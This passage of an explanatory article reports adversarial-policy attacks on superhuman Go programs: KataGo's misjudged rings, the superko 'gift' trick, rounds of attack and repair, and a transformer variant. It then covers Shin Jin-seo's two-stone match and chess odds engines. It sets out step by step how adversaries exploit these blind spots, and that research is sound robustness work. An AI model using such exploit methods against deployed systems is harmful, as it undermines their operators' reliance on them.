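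At move 74 the adversary starts to surround the ring from outside, which takes more than a hundred moves. KataGo's ring is now caught between the bait inside it and the adversary's stones around it. KataGo could still save the ring and win by a huge margin with a simple move that someone who has played for a few months might find, but it plays elsewhere. After White's move 189 the ring cannot escape, and its capture gives the adversary a winning lead.

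In games like this, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, and often until the move before it. The adversary's estimates, which come from its own network, change more gradually. Even when the adversary loses, it has usually built the trap. The team examined ten of its losses and found a ring, or a ring with one stone missing, in all of them. In four, the adversary missed a chance to capture the ring. In the other six, KataGo broke out, typically with moves that are also ordinary ways to finish a won game, so these escapes are poor evidence that it had detected the danger.

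The adversary used 600 visits a move in all the following tests, which were against KataGo without the passing patch.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already stronger than any human. At 10 million, it examines nearly 17,000 times as many positions as the adversary and needs over an hour per move on a fast home computer. The figures at the two highest settings are rough, since 36 wins in 50 games fits a true win rate anywhere from about 58% to 84%. But the attack clearly still works when KataGo searches for as long as is practical.

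The adversary plays poorly against humans. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points in the two games listed on *Human games*, a page of the project's website. When the team put it on KGS, a public Go server, it played more than 2,300 games and reached a beginner's rank of about 17 kyu. It searched for moves as if its human opponents were KataGo, which may have made it lose some games. Still, a novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, so the results are strongly non-transitive.

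### Other programs and human attackers

The same adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without any training against them. These win rates are low, but Wang points out that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human, the adversary's rate against ELF OpenGo, would have a rating of about 3,245 and rank among the best 250 players. The adversary again searched as if its opponent were KataGo, so an attacker trained against either program would probably do better.

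In a stronger test of the attack, Kellin Pelrine, a team member and strong amateur player, tried to use it himself. He studied the adversary's game records and then played without computer help. According to *Human games*, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by other people that was then the strongest program available on KGS. In the remaining game he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. By the Elo formula, that score would place him about 460 points above a program that no human could expect to beat in normal play, so a rating based on it would not measure his general strength.

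Pelrine then gave JBXKata005 head starts of three, five and nine stones and won each time. A top professional with a nine-stone head start would almost certainly beat any opponent, human or machine. Pelrine also won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits a move. He beat Leela Zero and KataGo at 100,000 visits too, though the team gives no win rate at that setting.

His game against KataGo at 100,000 visits shows that a person could carry out the method as a plan. He had the bait group in place by move 36, and by move 95 he had reached a position where KataGo's best move was to complete the ring. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210. He also had to keep enough territory elsewhere for the capture to decide the game, and to finish the encirclement before KataGo defended.

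*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay from early 2023, gives instructions for this attack but warns that most readers could not follow them, since Pelrine's amateur rank is comparable to an international master's in chess. Still, Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, report that other Go enthusiasts used the attack to beat Sai and FineArt, two more strong programs. The attack therefore requires real skill at Go, but far less than beating these programs by ordinary good play would.

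### Why the network misjudges rings

The leading explanation comes from Wu, KataGo's creator, in a reply to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in layers. At each layer, a point receives information only from the points next to it. To count the liberties of a large group, the network has to pass partial totals from stone to stone. A stone might receive a total of five from its neighbor on one side, add two liberties of its own and pass on seven.

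This works when the group branches like a tree, because each liberty enters the total once. In a ring, the running total can go around and add the same liberties again, so a ring with eight liberties could be counted as having 16 or 24. A group with that many liberties would win almost any capturing race, so KataGo would have no reason to defend it. To count correctly, the network would need to record which stones it had already included, which takes more of its capacity.

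Training put little pressure on the AI to learn the harder method. Wu estimated that large rings whose safety is in question arise naturally in less than 0.1% of games, and said one in a professional game is rare enough to make Go news. He was more than 70% confident in the general explanation.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from small changes to the board. In response to the essay's objection that KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group's liberties lie on the inside, Wu said this supports his view, because the errors appear specifically when there is a large ring. When he edited a position to break the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, the misjudgment went away. Wang and colleagues got the same result by changing one or two stones without affecting the best move or the fate of any group. They also found that two or three of the 256 channels in the network's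 26th layer responded very differently to whole and broken rings. After Wu added ring positions to KataGo's training, the largest changes in that layer were in the same channels. The team noted that the error may begin in an earlier layer, so these channel findings help locate the problem but don't confirm that the network counts liberties twice.

Wu tried test positions on Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, and all three badly misjudged the rings. They all learned by self-play and have convolutional networks, so either feature could be responsible. But *Vision transformer*, another page of the project's website, describes a program with a different type of network that is also vulnerable to the attack, so convolution can't be the whole cause. The shortage of rings in self-play games is still a plausible part of the explanation for every program tested.

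### Why more search helps only partly

With unlimited search, KataGo would detect the capture and avoid it. To test how much search it needs, Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits a move and gave it more search from the last position in each where it could still have won. It chose a winning move in two of the ten positions at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000 and eight at 500,000, which is within reach of a good computer.

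But the adversary in those games had trained only against versions of KataGo with up to 256 visits. Further training against deeper searches taught it to set longer traps. The average number of moves between KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture and the capture itself rose from 6.4 to 8.4. The team then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and gave it a billion. KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

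This resembles the horizon effect in chess, because the network keeps evaluating the ring as safe until a line of play reaches the capture. In the online discussion *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy*, an amateur of about 3-dan strength gave the example of a capturing race between groups with 21 and 20 liberties. A player who knows to count liberties can see at once who wins, but a program without that rule would have to search about 40 moves ahead. Old chess engines had a similar problem with fortresses, but a fortress usually earned only a draw, whereas the ring attack wins outright and Pelrine could set it up from an empty board.

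### Is KataGo still superhuman?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that the strongest Go programs are not superhuman if strong human players can beat them. One commenter objected that a machine had found the winning strategy, using 7–14% as much computation as KataGo's training, and that people had merely carried it out.

The essay's writer compared this with ordinary chess preparation. A player who studied Magnus Carlsen's games with a computer, found a refutation of one of his openings and won with it would get credit for the win. Pelrine could not have memorized every possible game, so he had to learn an idea and apply it in positions he had not seen before. The commenter replied that querying a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times would be a borderline case, because with enough computer help the human is no longer the one winning.

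The comparison with preparation is convincing for Pelrine's wins, because he chose every move himself and players are allowed to learn from teachers. The objection matters more when asking whether people would have found the weakness without a machine. They had used KataGo heavily for three years without finding it, which suggests they might not have found it for a long time. Nakamura and others found Rybka's flaw by playing against it, but finding KataGo's would have meant giving away most of the board to set up a position that hardly ever arises, with no sign until the end that the plan was working.

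Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "superhuman" means. If it means able to beat every human, including one who has prepared a special attack, KataGo was not superhuman in 2023. If it refers only to average-case strength, Pelrine's wins don't count against KataGo, because nobody was beating it with ordinary good moves. In 2026 even Shin Jin-seo won his match only with a two-stone head start.

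Participants in *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy* also argued about whether a human champion would do any better under the same kind of attack. One thought that a program might find a blind spot if it could travel back in time and play the same professional at the same moment millions of times, an experiment nobody can run. The amateur quoted above said that the programs seemed to be confused about these groups in a way that no human past the beginner stage would be.

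The clearer difference is that a professional who fell for the trap once would remember it, and others would hear about it, while a frozen KataGo will keep losing the same way until someone retrains it. Retraining has not been enough so far, because Tseng and colleagues were still beating updated versions with new forms of the ring attack in 2024.

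## Repairing Go programs and attacking them again

David Wu began repairing KataGo in December 2022. Rings whose safety is in doubt rarely come up in self-play, so he created such positions by hand and started 0.08% of the self-play games from them. KataGo learned from the results of those games. Online Go players kept finding other arrangements that fooled it. As these went into the training too, the share of games starting from prepared positions grew to a few tenths of a percent.

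Adversarial training protected KataGo against the published attack. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attackers' website, covers the May 2023 network, which had trained this way for five months. The original adversary had beaten the old network almost every time, but it lost 94.1% of 2,000 games to the new one, even though KataGo played without search. Tseng and colleagues later described the repaired program as never losing to that adversary.

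### New rings

The attackers then resumed training the adversary against the May 2023 network. The adversary still built rings, but in the middle of one side instead of the corner, and it won 188 of 400 games (47%) when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Search helped KataGo more than before. At 100,000 visits, the adversary won 7 of 40 games (17.5%), whereas the original attack had won 82% of games against the unrepaired network at a million visits.

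Tseng and colleagues repeated the exercise twice. Against the December 2023 version of KataGo, a newly retrained adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. They told Wu, who added positions from this attack to KataGo's training in February 2024, and by May the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen to 3%. The team then trained another adversary against the May 2024 version. It built a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. It was still improving when they stopped the run to save computing costs.

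People see all these rings as the same trick, and Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur would find the right defense, capturing the bait group, virtually every time. KataGo seems to learn each arrangement separately. Wu gives an example in an undated Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. An eye is usually false, meaning it won't keep a group alive, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it, but a ring can live with two eyes that look false by this rule. People get this wrong at first too, but they usually understand it after a few examples. The network needs examples across many combinations of eye sizes, liberties and neighboring groups, and Wu thinks there are too many to cover by hand.

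### The gift attack

The December 2023 network also had a weakness that didn't involve rings. The team found it by taking an early checkpoint of the adversary, saved before it had learned the ring attack, and training it against the repaired KataGo. The resulting adversary won 91% of games against KataGo playing at 512 visits, even though KataGo is already superhuman at 64.

The attack depends on a rule against repetition called positional superko, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. It works like this:

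1. The adversary places a group inside KataGo's territory. The group has one eye and is dead unless it can make a second.
2. Beside the group is a KataGo stone with an empty point on either side. KataGo fills the wrong one, making a pair of stones with a single liberty left.
3. The adversary fills that liberty and captures both stones. This is the gift.
4. KataGo would normally capture the capturing stone in return. But that would leave the board exactly as it stood before KataGo added its second stone, so the rule forbids it.
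5. KataGo has to play elsewhere. The adversary uses its next move to secure a second eye, and the dead group is alive.

*Positional adversarial training*, another page of the website, describes one such game. KataGo estimates its winning chances at 98% by move 24. It first offers two stones at move 206, when doing so is still harmless. At move 263 the adversary makes an eye at the top of the board, which would make it disastrous for KataGo to offer stones there again. KataGo does so at move 344, the adversary captures at 345, and the adversary's group is safe at 347. The same thing happens on the left side from move 366, and this decides the game.

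Tseng and colleagues found the gift hard to explain. KataGo had trained under this rule, its network's input marks the moves the rule forbids, and KataGo would gain nothing from the gift even if repetition were legal. A human would fill the other empty point and connect.

Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten earlier versions by hand with the original ring attack, studied the records and also beat KataGo with this attack. He took the left and bottom of the board and kept the score fairly close, because in some earlier attempts he had fallen too far behind for a gift to change the result. He prepared three places where KataGo might make a gift, and avoided leaving it any threats he would have to answer. Answering one would have changed the position elsewhere on the board and made the forbidden recapture legal. KataGo gave him stones at moves 193 and 215, reviving two dead groups, and soon resigned.

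KataGo was playing that game without search. Pelrine's attempts at 256 and 512 visits all failed because KataGo never offered the gift. According to the team, the attack works only if KataGo rates the gift as worth playing without searching the moves that follow. If there are better moves elsewhere, KataGo plays those; otherwise, its local search finds the danger a few moves ahead. The trained adversary can create the right conditions at 512 visits, but its win rate drops sharply beyond about 1,000. Training on the attack also stopped it, and the May 2024 network won all 200 test games against the same adversary at 512 visits.

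### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Wu's repairs used a tiny share of KataGo's training games. Tseng and colleagues tried a more intensive version, starting from the unrepaired 2022 network. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary strength. The adversary then trained against the repaired KataGo, and the team repeated this process for nine rounds. The exploiter agents used in training AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program, had a similar purpose.

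KataGo learned each defense quickly, and was soon winning over 95% of games against the latest adversary at 256 visits. It could still beat the earlier adversaries because their games were still in its training data. Its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though these adversaries play very badly apart from their one attack. The final version lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attacks it had trained on, including the original.

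The repaired program did much worse against new adversaries. After one more round of training, the last adversary won 59% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The team also trained two adversaries that had never played the intermediate versions, to imitate an outsider attacking the finished program. *Iterated adversarial training* describes both.

One adversary started from the early checkpoint that had not learned about rings, but it still developed a ring attack. It gets KataGo to build the ring partly out of bamboo joints, which are two pairs of stones facing each other across a two-point gap. A joint is normally secure because if the opponent plays at one point in the gap, the defender can connect at the other. The adversary surrounds the ring, leaving many of its own stones open to immediate capture, and threatens to split a joint. KataGo connects the joint when it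 should capture stones, which uses up the ring's liberties and lets the adversary take the whole group. This attack won 81% of games at 512 visits. The other adversary passes for its first few moves before setting up a fairly conventional ring, and it won 91%.

### A transformer instead of a convolutional network

Wu had suggested that convolutional networks misjudge rings because they pass information only between neighboring points. A vision transformer divides the board into small patches, and each layer can combine information from any of them. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program that used this design and trained it entirely through self-play.

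At 65,536 visits a move, the transformer has an estimated rating of about 3,970, slightly above the highest human rating on record. With slightly weaker settings, it won two of three games against professionals. Ryan Li won the other with the Flying Dagger, a difficult corner opening that early versions of KataGo also misplayed. KataGo's developer had fixed that by adding positions from the opening to its training, but the transformer was not trained on them. Li lost a second game after agreeing to avoid the opening.

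The original ring adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against this one at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. It also beat a convolutional program that the team had trained in the same way for comparison, so the weakness it exploited was not unique to transformers. In one position on an 11-by-11 board, the transformer gave White an 80% chance of winning although Black was winning. When the team swapped one stone to break the ring, the transformer's estimate of White's chance fell to 2%.

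The weakness appeared early in training and grew as the program became stronger. This fits the idea that self-play causes it, but no strong program trained another way was available for comparison. Tseng and colleagues also can't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

### What attacks and repairs cost

The table lists the new attacks in order. "Added training" is the training the adversary needed on top of an earlier version of itself, in days on one V100. The last column is the adversary's total training, including that of the earlier version, divided by the total training of the program under attack.

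| Program attacked | New attack | Win rate, by the program's visits per move | Added training (days) | Share of the program's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring on the side | 47% at 4,096 | 1,155 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 1,098 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 | about 1,700 | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 293 | 9% |
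| KataGo after nine rounds | Last adversary, retrained | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 5,114 over nine rounds | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Bamboo joints | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | 1,237 | 5% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Opening passes | 91% at 512; 5% at 4,096 | 211 | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring | 78% at 65,536 | 409 | 467% |

By the same accounting, the original attack on the 2022 network used 10% of its target's training, rather than the 14% based on Wang and colleagues' lower estimate of KataGo's training compute. The transformer is the exception because its own training took only 563 days, and the added training alone came to 73% of that.

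The low percentages are a poor guide to whether attacking takes less computing than repairing, because most of the program's training went into learning Go, which its developers would have done anyway. The nine-round experiment allows a better comparison because the team recorded how much computing both sides used. The nine repairs together took 282 days of computing, and the attacks took 5,114, or 18 times as much. KataGo's main training run suggests something similar. It used about 8,000 days of computing between December 2023 and May 2024. If 0.3% of that went into prepared positions, the repair took about 24 days, and the attack that beat it took 293.

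So fixing a known flaw took much less effort than finding the next one. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the home page of the attackers' website, even calls defending against any fixed attack "quick and easy". Tseng and colleagues still conclude that the balance favors the attacker, and for a frozen program this seems right. The attacker can study the finished version indefinitely and needs only one flaw, while the developer has to remove flaws that nobody has yet found. To look for them in advance, the developer has to run attacks as well, and in this experiment nine rounds of that weren't enough.

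The balance might be different if the program could change during the contest, as the poker program Libratus did when its developers made overnight repairs during a match. Tseng and colleagues propose testing defenses that update while an adversary is still learning. They also suggest looking for more efficient ways to generate attacks, since generating them used by far the most resources in their experiment and limited how many rounds they could run.

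### How much harder the repaired programs are to beat

The repairs partly worked. At 4,096 visits, none of the new attacks came close to the original attack's 97% win rate, and three of the seven attacks on repaired KataGo networks work only when KataGo searches fairly little. The adversary trained against the December 2023 network also built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the repair had stopped many other shapes from working.

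At a low search setting of 256 visits, however, the bamboo-joint adversary was winning over 60% of games after about 500 days of training, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the unrepaired program. Its win rate then stalled at 4% against 4,096 visits. This doesn't prove that the program is safe at that setting, since the last adversary from the nine rounds won 59% of games there despite never training against more than 512 visits. The original adversary also made little progress for several hundred days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search, so a stalled run might still improve.

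More search also helps less against adversaries than their playing strength would suggest. Tseng and colleagues compared how quickly a program's results improve with extra visits against an adversary and against a copy of itself held at a fixed setting. The program needed more visits to overcome the strongest adversaries than its own copy, although the copy plays far better Go. The nine rounds also weakened the program's ordinary play. The final version was about 107 rating points weaker than the 2022 network at 4,096 visits, though still clearly superhuman.

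The repairs hindered human players more in some cases than in others. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 KataGo at 512 visits with the ring attack trained against that version. He succeeded only after arranging for his last threat against the ring to capture something valuable as well, so that it looked like an ordinary good move. With the larger ring, he beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third try. The transformer was the easiest target, and he beat it at 65,536 visits. These are single wins by one expert who had the adversaries' games to study, so they show that a person can still carry out the attacks but not how reliably. His long run of wins against an unrepaired KataGo bot was much stronger evidence.

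### KataGo's current networks

Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is still unsolved. He expects there will always be some sufficiently large ring, with the right combination of features, that defeats a network trained on examples like his.

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) placed three transformer blocks among seven convolutional ones and trained the network on a million human games. In 24 games taken from Wang and colleagues, the probability of a successful attack was 24%, compared with 70% for a purely convolutional network of ten blocks. The combined network was also somewhat stronger in normal play. But they tested its resistance to attack on existing games and did not train a new adversary against it. Wu's repairs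 also did well against existing attacks and failed only when somebody trained a new one.

According to KataGo's training site, its main run began switching to transformers in August 2026, and its highest-rated network is now a transformer. Nobody appears to have published an attack on these networks. If their training still includes Wu's prepared positions, they may handle known rings better than Tseng and colleagues' transformer did. But the 2023 and 2024 versions had also improved against known rings, and they were still vulnerable to new ones.

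## Handicap matches: how much of the gap human study can close

KataGo's trouble with ring-shaped groups is a poor measure of how far humans trail it in ordinary play, which is what most players work on. Games without a handicap are a poor measure too, because a human who narrows a very wide gap still loses nearly every game. If the human starts with a handicap that makes the score level, an improvement of 200 rating points lifts the expected score from 50% to 76%, which would show up in a few dozen games. Organizers can also keep adjusting the handicap to hold the score level, and see whether the handicap shrinks over the years.

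The size of the handicap also depends on how well the program plays from behind. Most programs learned from games without a handicap against equally strong opponents, and that training matters a great deal in chess and possibly in Go.

In an even game of Go, Black moves first and White receives about 7.5 points in compensation, called komi. With a two-stone handicap, Black has two stones on the board before White's first move, and White usually gets only half a point. Nate Morse, a Go teacher who discussed the 2026 match with Lantz in *Go Lives*, values this handicap at 18 to 18.5 points. Part of the advantage comes from moving first almost without komi, and the rest from having an extra move.

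### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

Before the match, Shin had never beaten an AI with two stones in practice, and had a chance only with three, according to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026). The Korean news agency Yonhap, cited in 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), reported that most people in the Go world would have counted a single win as a success.

The three games took place in Seoul on 17, 19 and 21 July 2026. Shin had five hours for each game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo ran on four Nvidia RTX 3090 consumer graphics cards and had 20 seconds a move. It could not calculate during Shin's turns. Either player could resign only when at least 30 points behind or after losing a large group.

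The time limit probably weakened KataGo less than it seems. Four such cards can run tens of thousands of playouts in 20 seconds, and KataGo is stronger than any human at about 4,000. In Lee Sedol's experience, extra time for the human doesn't make up the difference on its own. He told Digital Today that he had played an AI at home, with unlimited time for himself and 20 seconds a move for the AI, and felt he could not win no matter how long he thought.

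In game 1, KataGo's move 3 approached a corner from an unusual distance. Shin said afterwards that two moves had wiped out everything he had prepared, and that he felt like asking to start again. KataGo has a handicap mode that favors moves a weaker opponent is likely to answer badly, and according to Morse, Shin took the strange move as a sign that the program was trying to exploit him. He played too defensively, then felt he had to make up for it and played too aggressively.

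Shin had hoped to reach the middle of the game still 13 points ahead, which he thought would be enough to hold on. At move 90 he made a slightly inaccurate push, which KataGo exploited at once, and he could then win only by killing a white group in the center. Hong Min-pyo, coach of the Korean national team, said in his commentary that victory had become almost impossible. The attack failed, Shin lost a large group of his own in the lower left, and he resigned after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*).

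In Game 2, Shin chose the Flying Dagger, the corner opening Ryan Li had used to beat Tseng and colleagues' transformer. Li was trying to exploit errors in the program's play, while Shin chose the opening because it is long, with some versions running to 50 moves or more, and because he had memorized the correct moves from KataGo's own analysis. When the opening ended, much of the board was full and Shin still had most of his lead.

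KataGo then attacked in the middle game, and Shin said he thought at one point that he was losing. He found the right reply, made no serious mistakes in the endgame and won by 4.5 points after 4 hours and 50 minutes. Korean reports put the game at 290 moves, while 羊城晚报 puts it at 299. Morse said nobody had survived a fight like this against KataGo before, though he thought handicap mode would have made it harder.

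In game 3, KataGo opened differently, but Shin kept the position quiet. At move 80 he began an attack that helped him build a large area from the top of the board to the center, which he turned into territory. He won by 11.5 points in 221 moves. Morse said professionals who beat the Chinese program FineArt with the same two-stone handicap usually win by 0.5 to 3.5 points, and he doubted anyone had ever won by 11.5.

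Shin's own explanation was that he had stopped copying AI. Live in the Future's *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* quotes him as saying that imitating AI moves had led him into heavy fighting and easy losses, and that he learned to build the board in his own style. He also thought KataGo was "too perfect" because it would not take an unlikely gamble to turn a lost game around.

That last remark describes a real limitation of standard KataGo, which chooses moves as if its opponent will reply much as it would. It gives no weight to how hard a position is for a human. In game 2, a slightly inferior move early in the Flying Dagger would have taken Shin out of the sequence he had memorized and left more of the board open. Nothing in KataGo's method favored that move, because the sequence is about even when both players know it.

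### Spending a lead to simplify the game

Morse thinks that Shin calculated variations at least as well as KataGo during the match, but that the program was better at judging which of several playable positions was better. Humans therefore tend to fall behind gradually, losing a fifth of a point on one move and a tenth on another, without any single move looking like a mistake.

A player with a head start can respond by reducing the number of difficult decisions. Suppose Black starts 18.5 points ahead, plays 110 moves, and loses an average of 0.17 points to the machine on each. Black gives up 18.7 points in total and loses the game by 0.2. If Black plays 25 of those moves from a memorized opening without losing any points, the other 85 lose about 14.5 points and Black wins by about 4.

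Black can also simplify the game. A safe move that gives up a point may be worth playing if it ends a fight in which Black would probably lose three. Morse saw Shin do this repeatedly in game 3, and thought Shin gave up most of the ground deliberately. Over the whole game, Shin gave up only about 7 points, or 0.06 for each of his moves.

Morse points out that 7 points is roughly what Black gains by moving first without komi, so the same play would have made a close game with no second stone, but he doesn't believe it would have turned out that way. He is probably right. Shin could play safe moves because he was far ahead. From a level start, each point he gave up for safety would have put him behind, and he would have had to complicate the game to catch up, which he tried in game 1 without success.

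Live in the Future makes a similar calculation for all three games. It subtracts the final margin from the handicap, gets a gap of at least 18 points in game 1, 13.5 in game 2 and 7 in game 3, and concludes that the gap depends on the human's style. Style probably matters, but these figures can't show how much. A player who is ahead tries to win safely rather than by the largest margin, so the final margin is a poor measure of skill. The style also changed only once, after game 1, and a single early surprise may explain the loss in that game just as well.

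### What the result can show

Shin's 2–1 score is compatible with almost any true winning chance per game, from about 9% to 99%. If he had a 10% chance in each game, he would win at least two of three about 3% of the time. His chance under these conditions was therefore probably higher than 10%, but the score doesn't show whether he was the underdog or the favorite. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes the two stones and extra time as an attempt to give both sides roughly equal chances, and the result is consistent with that too.

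Shin said he had not beaten AI but was convinced he had narrowed the gap (김은영, 2026, *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신”*). The best evidence for this is that he had never won with two stones in practice. But practice games probably don't have five hours of thinking time and a large prize, so those conditions may explain some or all of the difference. To show improvement, the same player, or players of the same rank, would have to play the same frozen version of KataGo under the same rules several years apart.

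Some headlines left out the handicap, including PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* and 서울신문's *신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리* (2026). The 서울신문 headline calls Shin the first human to break through KataGo's wall, although the summary below it mentions the two stones. The headline of 천 (2026), *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, includes them, and the article says more exactly that Shin was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game.

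Before Shin, Kellin Pelrine had beaten KataGo on even terms with the ring attack, and had even won after giving it a head start. Shin didn't use that attack, and Morse thinks it would have been pointless, since the aim was to see how well Shin could play Go. Shin says that beating AI on even terms is impossible at present.

### Earlier handicap games

Professionals had been taking two stones from programs for years, mostly in casual games. In January 2018, a few months after losing to AlphaGo, Ke Jie took two stones from FineArt and resigned after 77 moves. Lee Sedol played his retirement match in December 2019 against HanDol, a Korean program. He won the first game, with two stones, after HanDol blundered in a fight. He then lost an even game and another game with two stones. White still received the usual komi in Lee's handicap games, so his head start was about 7 points smaller than Shin's.

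| Date | Players | Handicap | Human's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Ke Jie and FineArt | Two stones | Lost |
| December 2019 | Lee Sedol and HanDol | Two stones, with full komi for White | One win, one loss |
| Casual games online | Professionals and FineArt | Two stones, a minute a move for each side | About 10% wins |
| Practice before July 2026 | Shin and AI programs | Two stones | No wins |
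| Practice before July 2026 | Shin and AI programs | Three stones | Some chance of winning |
| July 2026 | Shin and KataGo | Two stones and far more time | Two wins, one loss |

Morse estimated the FineArt figure, and he puts the very best professionals slightly above 10%. His estimate is more useful than any single match because it comes from many games, but both sides play quickly, which favors the machine. Two stones are clearly too few for most professionals at that speed, though they may be about right for the strongest one with five hours to play.

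The programs improved over the same period, so a handicap that stayed at two stones would mean that humans had improved by about as much. The programs may not have much room left to improve, however. Morse believes KataGo is within about 14 points of perfect play, and perhaps within 7 or 8. If so, the best humans would need at most a little over 30 points against a perfect player, and further progress in the programs could not add much to the handicap.

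His main reason is that the top programs can barely beat each other. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because programs that learned in similar ways can share the same errors. KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all misjudged rings, and close games between them would not have revealed it. Perfect play also may not be the hardest test for a human, because a perfect player who is losing has no reason to prefer one losing move to another. A program built to beat humans can choose the move that people are most likely to answer wrongly, and chess already has programs that do this.

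### Chess odds before Leela

In chess, the stronger side gives odds by starting without a pawn or a piece. After humans stopped beating top engines on even terms, several grandmasters played odds matches against them.

| Date | Players | Odds | Score, human first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Jaan Ehlvest and Rybka | A pawn | 2.5–5.5 |
| 2008 | Vadim Milov and Rybka | A pawn, or a rook for a knight or bishop | 4–2 |
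| January 2016 | Hikaru Nakamura and Komodo | Different in each game | 1.5–2.5 |
| 2020 | David Smerdon and Komodo | A knight | 5–1 |

Milov's score excludes his games against Rybka on even terms, which he lost 0.5–1.5. Nakamura was one of the best players in the world when he faced Komodo, a leading commercial engine. He had 45 minutes a game plus 15 seconds a move. He drew the three games in which he had extra material and lost the fourth, in which he had free opening moves instead.

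These matches suggest that a grandmaster needed a handicap of between a pawn and a knight to score evenly at rapid or slower speeds, which is a wide range because a knight is worth about three pawns. Smerdon, who was well below Nakamura's level, still won easily with a knight handicap at 15 minutes a game plus 10 seconds a move.

His result fitted the general view that no engine could give a grandmaster a knight and still win. The method was to trade pieces whenever possible. When each side has a queen, two rooks and a few smaller pieces, an extra knight is a small part of the total force. After enough equal trades, it may be the only piece left besides the kings and pawns, and the side that has it usually wins. Each trade also leaves fewer chances to make a mistake. A human with an extra knight is in much the same position as Shin with his two stones, and trading pieces serves the same purpose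 as filling the board.

Ordinary engines did little to prevent this. An alpha-beta search scores each move by the opponent's best reply, so when the engine is a knight down, every move scores as losing. It then picks the move that loses by the smallest margin, which may well be a trade that makes the human's task easier.

### Engines trained to give odds

Developers working with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero, have since made versions for playing without a knight, a rook or a queen. They optimized the networks for these unequal positions and for opponents much weaker than the engine. People can play these versions free on the chess site Lichess, as bots such as LeelaKnightOdds, LeelaRookOdds and LeelaQueenOdds.

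The difference from an ordinary engine is easiest to see by writing the value of a move m as an average over the replies r that this opponent might make:

V(m) = Σ q(r) · V(m, r)

q(r) is the probability that the opponent chooses reply r, and V(m, r) is the engine's chance of winning after move m and that reply. Suppose a safe move gives the engine a 5% chance of winning whatever the human does, while a trap gives it 2% if the human finds the one correct reply and 60% otherwise. Against an opponent who finds that reply four times out of five, the trap gives the engine a 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 60% = 13.6% chance of winning. An engine that assumes perfect replies would rate the trap at 2% and play the safe move instead.

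If its training games include enough unequal contests, the engine's network can learn which positions weaker players tend to lose, so it doesn't need to work out this sum explicitly for each opponent. In practice the odds versions avoid trades, keep the position crowded, and play theoretically unsound moves that can only be refuted by several exact moves in a row. A grandmaster can handle one such problem, but the engine can set another on almost every move while the human's clock runs down.

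The effect has been large. The version of Leela that plays without a knight now regularly beats grandmasters in fast games, with the same handicap that was more than enough for Smerdon to beat Komodo. Speed explains part of this, because most games against the bots are blitz, and a human with more time can check for more traps. Even without its queen, Leela can beat strong amateurs in blitz, though a grandmaster should normally win.

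Rybka, Komodo and Stockfish gained hundreds of rating points during the years when grandmasters still thought a knight handicap was safe, so greater strength in even games is unlikely to explain the whole change. The odds versions of Leela probably gained most of their advantage by modeling the opponent better. A measured handicap therefore reflects both how strongly the engine plays and how well it targets human errors.

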